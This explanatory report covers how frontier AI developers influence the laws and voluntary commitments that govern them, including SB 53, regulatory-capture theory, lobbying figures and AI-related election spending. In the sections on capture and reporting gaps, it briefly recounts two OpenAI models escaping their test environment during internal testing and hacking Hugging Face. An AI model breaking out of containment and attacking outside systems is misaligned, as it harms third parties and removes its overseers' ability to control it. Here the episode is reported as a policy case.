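# How far frontier AI developers shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them

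## What it means for a developer to shape the rules that bind it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division). The rules they work under range from promises on their own websites to statutes with penalties, and the developers have helped write many of them.

California requires the largest AI developers to write some of the rules that bind them. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required each of them to keep a safety framework, a published document that says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish this document, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.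 The statute lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, including the thresholds at which the company would treat a capability as a possible source of catastrophe, but the company picks those thresholds. It must review the framework every year and may rewrite it at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025).

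The state can penalise a company for breaking a rule that the company wrote, and the company can reduce that risk by writing a weaker rule, if it is willing to do so publicly. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The group accuses OpenAI of not following its own framework; OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. The argument for this arrangement is that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and AI changes so fast that a legislature which prescribes detailed safeguards may prescribe the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) therefore favours letting companies design their own practices while public bodies check the companies' claims.

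### Endogenous and exogenous rules

Economists call a variable endogenous when the process under study determines it, and exogenous when it comes from outside. By extension, a rule is endogenous to the extent that its content or force depends on what the firms bound by it do. Rules vary in how endogenous they are, and those in SB 53 alone cover most of the range. The capability thresholds in a company's framework are almost wholly endogenous. The legislature sets the ceiling on penalties, which a company can lobby to lower but can't change itself.

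The first of the ten subjects falls somewhere in between. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The companies form that consensus together, and no single one controls it. If they all tested their models less, less testing would become the consensus practice without any lobbying.

A developer can influence how strongly a rule binds it even when it did not shape what the rule says. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns permit. An outsider checking whether the developer followed its framework has to start from what the developer chose to disclose.

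### Six layers of rules and four questions

A rule's place on this scale depends on who writes it, who can change it, who judges compliance, and what the consequences of a breach are. The rules on frontier AI form six layers, ordered roughly from those developers shape most to those they shape least.

The company's own safety framework comes first. Where no statute requires it, the framework is self-regulation, a rule the firm sets for itself.

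In a joint industry commitment, several firms make the same promise. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a summit in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine governance schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that the text was probably negotiated with the firms in the weeks before the summit.

A code of practice fills in the detail of a broadly worded law. Providers of general-purpose AI models may sign the European Union's code to show how they meet their legal duties. Working groups led by academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the code, with comments from companies and civil society.

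Technical standards are specifications that committees at a standards body agree on, and these committees usually include company engineers. In Europe, harmonised standards are written at the European Commission's request. If a product follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

The fifth layer is statutes aimed at AI, such as SB 53. The last is general law, the rules on negligence, fraud, consumer protection and computer crime that legislatures and courts made for everybody, mostly before any frontier developer existed.

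| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who judges compliance | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company | The company | The company, with critics looking on | Reputation, unless a statute adds a penalty |
| Joint industry commitment | The signatories, often with a host government | The signatories; any of them can also walk away | Each signatory; outside groups publish grades | Reputation |
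| Code of practice | Appointed experts, after comments from firms and others | The EU's AI Office, through a new round of drafting | The AI Office | Loss of an accepted way to show compliance; fines attach to the law underneath |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | The same committees | The firm, an auditor or a regulator | Loss of a certificate or of the presumption of conformity |
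| Statute aimed at AI | A legislature | The legislature, or a higher one that overrides it | A named official or agency, then the courts | The penalty in the statute |
| General law | Legislatures and courts | Legislatures and courts | Courts, when victims or the state sue | Damages, court orders, sometimes prosecution |

The layers depend on one another, and a rule can move between them one feature at a time. SB 53, for example, changed how company safety frameworks are enforced. The company still writes and revises its framework, but the California Attorney General can now sue it over a breach, and no one else can under the statute. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September 2026 that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

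The maximum penalty in the cost column is small for firms of this size. The duty to keep a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. Purely voluntary commitments carry weaker consequences still. The Midas Project graded companies on the Seoul commitments and, according to CSIS, gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse, but a bad grade had no legal consequence.

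The authority to change a rule may be split. Starting in January 2027, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers SB 53 covers, but it cannot make the updates itself.

The reader will meet three laws and one bill repeatedly:

- SB 53 is the California statute described above, in force since 1 January 2026.
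- The RAISE Act is New York's counterpart, which a March 2026 amendment brought close to California's law, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, explain; it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI across the European Union and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and secure them against intruders.
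- The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, that would set uniform national rules on risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026); LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee.

### Influence and capture

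A developer that writes a rule, or helps write it, has influenced that rule. Whether the influence is objectionable is a separate question. The objectionable kind is usually called "capture", a term used more loosely in public argument than in research. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts its definition from the work of Daniel Carpenter, Liam Wren-Lewis and Ernesto Dal Bó. Under that definition, regulatory capture occurs when a policy outcome both goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism, such as lobbying or hiring former officials.

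This two-part definition of capture is broader than the one common in AI debates, which goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work. In Stigler's model, established firms seek strict rules, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Under the two-part definition, a firm can also capture policy by successfully lobbying to weaken a rule, or by leaving the rule alone and getting the enforcing agency's budget cut.

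To see how the two parts can differ, suppose a state requires developers to report serious safety incidents. Its lawmakers must decide whether this requirement covers models still in testing, which the public cannot yet use.

| | The public gains from the result | The public loses from the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers influenced it** | A developer warns lawmakers that models can break out during tests, and they extend the duty to testing | Developers persuade lawmakers to exempt testing, and serious break-outs stay hidden: regulatory capture |
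| **Developers did not influence it** | Lawmakers extend the duty on the advice of independent researchers | Lawmakers think only of released models and leave testing out by oversight |

A recent case comes close to the top left cell. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of the incidents that developers would have to watch for, and a legislator might want a wider one. But if California adopted the change and learned of such escapes sooner, the public would have gained from a developer's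 influence. Wei and colleagues also say that some industry participation is desirable, because regulators need the technical knowledge that companies have.

The definition's weak point is the phrase "the public interest". Wei and colleagues decline to say which AI policy outcomes count as capture, because people disagree about what the regulation is for. For example, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which reviews the laws of California, New York and Illinois, regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Readers who agree will not regard SB 53's light requirements as capture, however hard the companies lobbied for them, but readers who think outside audits are indispensable may well do so, even if both groups accept the same account of the lobbying.

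### Why agreement does not prove influence

The second part of the definition raises a problem of evidence, which the reporting gap in SB 53 illustrates. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 amid strong industry opposition. Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. If pressure from developers produced the gap and left the public worse off, the gap is capture. If the drafters did not foresee that a model would break into another company during a test, the gap belongs in the bottom right cell.

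The law suits the developers in many respects. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of it codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow, and that Anthropic, when it endorsed the bill, noted how closely the requirements matched its own. This could suggest that the companies got this law because they wanted it, and there is some evidence for that. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after the tech industry lobbied them. CSIS traces one specific change, a duty to retain an outside evaluator that was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before the final text.

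Other people also tried to influence the bill. The official bill analysis, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), names three advocacy groups as the bill's source and no developer. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, attributes the transparency duties to the recommendations of an expert working group convened by the governor. If experts study what the more careful companies do and recommend it for everyone, the resulting law will resemble company practice even without lobbying. Shared ideas seldom come from one source in the wider process, which CSIS describes as a "coevolution" in which the same academics, civil society organisations and handful of companies worked on state bills, the EU code and the international commitments at about the same time.

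CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This second pattern is just as ambiguous, because it would result either from successful lobbying or from governors who had their own reasons to be wary of burdening an industry they wanted to keep.

It can be hard to establish what a company wanted. Constantin describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once fought. Brookings, writing closer to the time, put OpenAI among the companies that had not opposed it but had argued for a single federal rule. Both descriptions may be fair, since a firm can work for a different outcome without formally opposing a bill. But a researcher who compares the law with OpenAI's wishes will get different results depending on which description they adopt. A rule that developers dislike may still reflect their influence, because it might have been stricter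 without them.

To say that a firm caused a rule is to say that the rule would have been different without the firm's influence. Some evidence bears on this better than mere agreement between the firm's position and the rule. If a provision disappears from a dated draft soon after a company asks for its removal, and nobody else was asking, that is fairly strong evidence. Comparing states also helps. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation in its law while California and New York dropped it, although largely the same companies gave lawmakers their views in all three states. Either lobbying alone did not decide the outcome, or the companies wanted different things in different states.

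These tests all miss one kind of influence. After seeing a governor veto a bill that industry campaigned against, a legislator may leave the contested provisions out of the next bill before any company asks. The drafts of that bill will then show no change that could be traced to a company.

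## Why a developer may want strict rules, weak rules or one rule everywhere

Judging whether a developer got its way on a rule requires knowing what it wanted, and a company's public statements are an uncertain guide. Economists instead ask what a profit-seeking firm would want from its regulators. They have found reasons for a firm to want strict rules, to want weak ones, and to care more about having a single rule than about how strict it is.

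### Rules that keep competitors out

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it mainly benefits them. US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. Stigler thought refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with any new refiners. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

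Voters put up with such policies because each voter loses so little. Spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, $5 billion came to about $25 a person, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile, while the refiners had a great deal at stake. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public (ProMarket, 2021).

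Some of Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found that states tended to set tighter limits where railway hauls were short and trucks therefore threatened the railways most. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a legislator concerned only about road damage would have wanted. Stigler's other test looked at when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, and he called its results not robust. A retrospective on ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

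Requiring a licence to build powerful AI would be a clear case of control over entry. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. OpenAI led the market at the time, and Stigler's theory predicts that a market leader will ask for licensing. Altman also urged the senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source projects, which is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to block newcomers. But a newcomer would have lost that protection at about the point where its models became good enough to threaten OpenAI's.

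### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from a rule that excludes nobody outright. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose the dominant firm can take some step, such as lobbying for a mandatory product standard, that makes production dearer for everyone. The small firms cut their output, and the market price rises. Even if the dominant firm sells no more than before, the step pays as long as

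*rise in the market price > rise in the dominant firm's average cost.*

If the standard adds $4 to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit and $1 to the dominant firm's average cost, and the price rises by $3, the dominant firm earns $2 more on every unit. The price rises most when customers are reluctant to buy less. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable at once, even if the rivals survive, whereas a firm that sells below cost to ruin a competitor has to lose money first.

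AI safety rules only partly fit this model. Writing a risk framework or hiring evaluators is a fixed cost, because it costs about the same however many customers a developer has. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost harms small firms mainly by making the whole business unprofitable or deterring people from starting one, since it doesn't make serving one more customer more expensive.

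Suppose a safety law costs each developer it covers $10 million a year, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million (0.02% of revenue) | $10 million (0.02%) |
| $600 million | $10 million (1.7%) | $10 million (1.7%) |
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | Nothing |

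If the law covers everyone, it costs the smallest developer 1,000 times as much as the largest, relative to revenue. A small developer that would have made a profit of $5 million, or 10 percent of revenue, loses $5 million instead. This difference is the basis for the claim that safety rules protect incumbents, and there are precedents in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the US requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close. Such rules may reduce competition even if they do more good than harm.

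However, the large developer also pays $10 million, so it gains less than the percentages suggest. If the small developer closes and all of its $50 million in sales goes to the large one, the large one must keep more than 20 cents of every dollar as profit to come out ahead. The rule is a good investment only if it removes many small rivals, or one that would have grown large.

Exempting developers with revenue below $500 million reverses the result. The largest developer now pays to comply while the smallest doesn't, so the law slightly narrows the incumbent's lead. SB 53 sets its main threshold at that level, but the exemption is partial. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the revenue test counts affiliates, so a small laboratory controlled by a large group isn't exempt. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations,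 whatever its revenue, must also publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those duties cost some money, but they don't include producing a framework or sending the state regular risk summaries.

The exemption might surprise Stigler's followers more than it would have surprised Stigler, who observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market and that regulators' favours reflect this. Under the oil import limits, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

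An exemption for smaller companies weakens the entrenchment argument but doesn't eliminate it. Relative to revenue, the burden on a developer that has just passed $500 million is more than 80 times as heavy as the burden on a $50 billion competitor. Wharton's *SB 53* notes that exempt companies may still face pressure from investors and customers to meet the same standards. The threshold could also change, since California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that laws aimed at particular technologies entrench incumbents because large firms are likely to shape them. The current exemption doesn't fully answer this argument, since the same firms can influence later amendments.

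Whether a safety rule keeps out competitors therefore depends largely on the kind of rule. A disclosure duty costing a few million dollars is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to train a frontier model. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. But a licence requirement can keep out even a rich competitor, because the agency can refuse or delay the licence.

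### Weaker rules, or the same rule everywhere

Incumbents can also use their influence to get rid of rules. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it "corrosive capture" when organised firms make regulation less robust than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They suggest that firms may find this easier than building barriers to entry because lower compliance costs benefit every company in an industry, so all of them can lobby with one message. A barrier to entry helps some firms at the expense of others.

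In *Conclusion*, from the same volume, Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to weaken rules is now probably much more common than pressure to extend them. In 17 interviews about AI by Wei and colleagues, most experts worried chiefly about weak rules or none, and only three raised the use of regulation against competitors. Ball (2025), who is sceptical of regulators, likewise finds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have seldom lobbied for protection from competition in recent decades. These are all informed opinions, and none is based on a count of what companies had asked for. One of the three interviewees also thought that developers had no use yet for regulatory barriers against competitors because they had not turned their models into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds.

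A company that operates nationally also benefits from uniform rules, so a developer that asks for one rule isn't necessarily asking for a weak one. If ten states passed different rules that each cost $10 million a year to follow, and a developer could reuse none of its work, it would pay $100 million a year. The developer would save money under any single national rule that cost less than that, even one several times stricter than any of the ten. In practice, the saving would be smaller because state requirements overlap.

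A company that asks for one federal rule in place of state laws may still want a weaker rule. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal regulators in the 1990s and early 2000s stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. They treat federal override of state rules as a favourite method of deregulation in that period. Wharton reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all pushed for federal legislation to block state AI laws. To tell whether these companies wanted uniform rules or weak ones, we would need to know what they would have accepted in place of the state laws.

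### Profit and conviction

Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and expected the affected industries to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some of their representatives feared that he would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because drinkers had nowhere else to buy alcohol that day. The moral supporters give such a law its public justification, while those who profit from it supply politicians with resources.

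The investor Marc Andreessen applied this theory to AI in a 2023 essay and cast company heads who called for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he co-founded, backs start-ups, and Wei and colleagues cite both him and the firm as examples of corporate actors whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. The opponents of regulation form a similar coalition of researchers who believe in open access to models and investors who would save money.

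Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory explains why safety campaigners and a large company might back the same bill, but it doesn't reveal the company's motive. An AI developer may support a rule both because it believes in the rule and because it would profit from it, which makes Anthropic's praise for SB 53 hard to interpret. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that their competitors have to catch up while they need not spend more. Such a law would raise rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman describe, but would hardly raise Anthropic's own.

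SB 53 would hardly raise the rivals' costs either, though, because it spares small developers most of its duties and the major ones already claimed to do much of what it requires. Anthropic may still have benefited, since a company that spends heavily on safety for fear of a catastrophe is at a disadvantage to competitors that spend less, and a common rule reduces that disadvantage. A company would ask for such a rule whether its motives were sincere or calculating.

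Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring motives from such results. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could also have kept the rule in place. They also require evidence of the industry's intent before they call something capture, and they admit that this strict standard may lead them to miss some cases.

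A company's position is better evidence of its motives when it goes against the company's commercial interests. If a developer backs a safety rule that burdens it more than it burdens competitors, it is more likely acting from conviction than self-interest. If it opposes a rule that it could meet more easily than its challengers, it probably isn't trying to keep them out of the market.

According to Wharton, Meta acknowledged good points in SB 53 without endorsing it, and wanted federal law to displace state rules. Few companies could absorb a fixed compliance cost more easily, so Stigler's theory predicts that Meta would have been more enthusiastic. Its position fits better with the account in which capture weakens rules. Salop and Scheffman's model is also consistent with Meta's position, because compliance costs depend on how a company does business as well as on its size. Ball notes that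 developers who release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, often cannot monitor how people use the models. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on such releases, so a duty to monitor users would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 53 placed excessive burdens on AI companies and added to a growing precedent for state regulation. The complaint about burdens is weak for start-ups that the law largely exempts, but the complaint about precedent is stronger because a later law might not exempt them.

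OpenAI's positions are hard to explain with any theory that assigns a firm one fixed preference. Two years after Altman called for licensing, the company stopped short of endorsing SB 53, a much milder measure, and sought to keep states from regulating AI. Its interests or its views may have changed. It is also easier to favour regulation in general, when no bill is under consideration, than to accept particular duties. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Altman's testimony is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if Congress had drafted a licensing bill.

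### Would developers capture a central regulator?

Licensing requires an agency, and a common argument against creating one is that the industry it regulates may capture it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older.

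Ball argues that officials who oversee a complex technology depend on the companies for information and can come to defer to them through regular contact, even without corruption. He adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and other well-organised professions, which would also lobby a central agency, perhaps for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with their work. One powerful regulator would give all these groups a single place to obstruct the technology.

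Carpenter and Moss reply that people diagnose capture too readily and treat it as all or nothing. Olney's letter shows only what he expected the commission to do. In Carpenter and Moss's formula, the public is better off with a regulation as long as *B* − *K* − *C* is greater than zero, where *B* is the regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, and *C* the value that capture destroys. If the benefits are 100, the costs 40 and the loss to capture 30, abolishing the agency would lose the public a net benefit of 30. Abolition or wholesale replacement would make sense only if capture destroyed more than 60, and they suspect that such cases are rare.

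They also argue that agencies can resist capture with the help of courts, public comment procedures, independent experts and officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Some famous examples of capture look doubtful. In one chapter, David Moss and Jonathan Decker find essentially no evidence that incumbent broadcasters were behind the US radio regulator's refusal to open more of the spectrum in 1927, although historians of regulation often blame them for it. Moss and Decker note that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

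This reply shows that a regulator need not be hopelessly captured, but it doesn't show how an AI regulator would fare. Its evidence comes mostly from established American agencies, whereas an AI agency would at first face a handful of companies that know far more about the technology than it does. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the volume, modelled that kind of situation and found that complexity can push even a public-spirited regulator towards decisions that favour industry, but that the public may still do better than under a ban or no regulation at all. Declining to create an agency doesn't remove industry influence either, because companies can lobby for that outcome too.

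Ball's alternative is to let several private bodies compete to certify developers. Developers would volunteer for this oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. A developer could look for the most lenient certifier, a danger that Ball recognises and tries to limit with safeguards. The government would still have to authorise and supervise the certifiers, so his plan would leave a public agency that developers might capture, though a smaller one.

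## Lobbying and election spending

Frontier AI developers in the United States lobby officials for particular rules, or for none, and spend far more trying to influence who those officials are. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and by September it had given $40 million to a political group.

### What federal disclosures count and miss

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company with its own lobbyists to report every quarter how much it spent on lobbying, which issues and bills it lobbied on, who did the lobbying, and which parts of government they contacted. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026 and named seven lobbyists, who contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. The subjects listed include export controls, energy infrastructure, a children's online safety bill and AI "Legislation, Regulations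 and Standards". The report doesn't give Anthropic's position on any of them, because the law doesn't require it. Filers also don't have to divide their spending by issue, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* points out, so the reports can't show how much a developer spent lobbying on safety rules.

Lobbying spending is easy to double count because outside firms file separate reports on each client, while a company's own report is already supposed to include what it pays them. OpenAI reported $1.02 million for the same quarter, and the Revolving Door Project lists another $330,000 that OpenAI paid to four outside firms. Adding the two figures probably counts the $330,000 twice.

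Federal reports leave out a good deal:

- **State lobbying.** States run their own disclosure systems. A California filing by OpenAI (2026) names a committee on children and AI that the company sponsors, and that activity doesn't appear in its federal totals.
- **Trade associations.** These groups report what they spend but not which member paid for it. TechNet, one of the main technology associations, spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).
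- **Think tanks.** A company that pays for policy research or a conference isn't lobbying in the legal sense, even if the results reach the same officials.
- **Unregistered advisers.** People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying don't have to register. Bloomberg Government gives the example of a firm that advises a defence AI company on its message without registering to lobby for it, so nobody outside knows the fee.

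### What the five developers reported

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from Axios (2025), except for Anthropic's. Anthropic's low figure for 2023 is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and its other figures for those two years are from PowerMap (2026).

Anthropic's early figures are approximate because they come from PowerMap, a less established source than the others. The 2025 totals for the three large companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, OpenAI's from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Anthropic's from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios and from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*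 (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | about 2.4 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 | just under 3.0 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic | 0.21–0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most in Big Tech. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives only a combined figure for the two specialist AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia, about $7.5 million, up 23 percent on the second quarter. The rise is informative, but the total isn't comparable with the figures in the table. The three companies' own second-quarter reports add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's growth rate implies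 about $6.1 million for the same quarter, probably because POGO also counts reports from outside lobbying firms.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown from almost nothing, but their combined $5.75 million in the first half of 2026 was less than half of Meta's $13.1 million. Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and its recent filings list children's online safety, privacy, encryption and energy along with AI transparency. Google lobbied on at least a dozen bills about AI and children's safety in late 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Microsoft lobbied on subjects including tax, digital trade, software patents and AI in education.

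OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity, privacy and cloud infrastructure in its lobbying filings. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* collects the company's earlier filings, which named bills on AI risk management and on deceptive AI content in elections. Anthropic's filings relate most closely to frontier AI, covering safety standards, export controls and the Defense Department's terms for buying AI.

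Other industries lobby on AI too, sometimes against the developers. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers spent more on registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did.

### Three days in Austin

Sponsored travel gives lobbyists a lot of officials' time and attention. In late May 2026, the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that they met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The travelers included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force.

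The institute's parent is a trade association that lobbies for technology companies. House rules generally limit organisations that employ lobbyists to paying for one-day events, but a nonprofit that employs none may pay for longer trips. An association can therefore offer more time with aides through a separate institute than it could pay for itself.

Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would set federal AI rules and stop states from adding new ones for three years. The trade association praised it. The trip probably had little to do with most of the text, since a draft that long would have taken more than four days to write. The trip could have mattered more afterwards, when the aides advised their bosses on amendments and on whether to support the bill. Aides may also have learned useful things about the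 technology in Austin. The worry is that companies with a stake in the bill chose what they saw, and consumer groups that opposed the draft would struggle to pay for a similar trip.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and their donors

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It has to disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby and can also spend on elections, as long as politics isn't its main purpose, and it usually doesn't have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the public may never learn who originally gave the money.

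Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI campaign-finance networks, is a super PAC with an affiliate for each party. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and favours light regulation under a single set of national rules. The opposing network centres on Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, and favours stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of those super PACs in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic chose to announce its first donation to the nonprofit, so the public knows where much of its money came from.

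Press reports often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, but the money behind the two networks differs in kind.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action | $40 million in two donations |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | His own | Public First PAC | $1 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Their own | Leading the Future | Among the largest donors |
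| The Brockmans | Their own | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their own, by one account | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs | "Tens of millions" pledged |

Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) gives the figures for Andreessen and Horowitz. But WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) names their venture capital firm, an investor in OpenAI, as the funder. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reports both of Anthropic's donations, and Issue One (2025) reports Meta's pledge.

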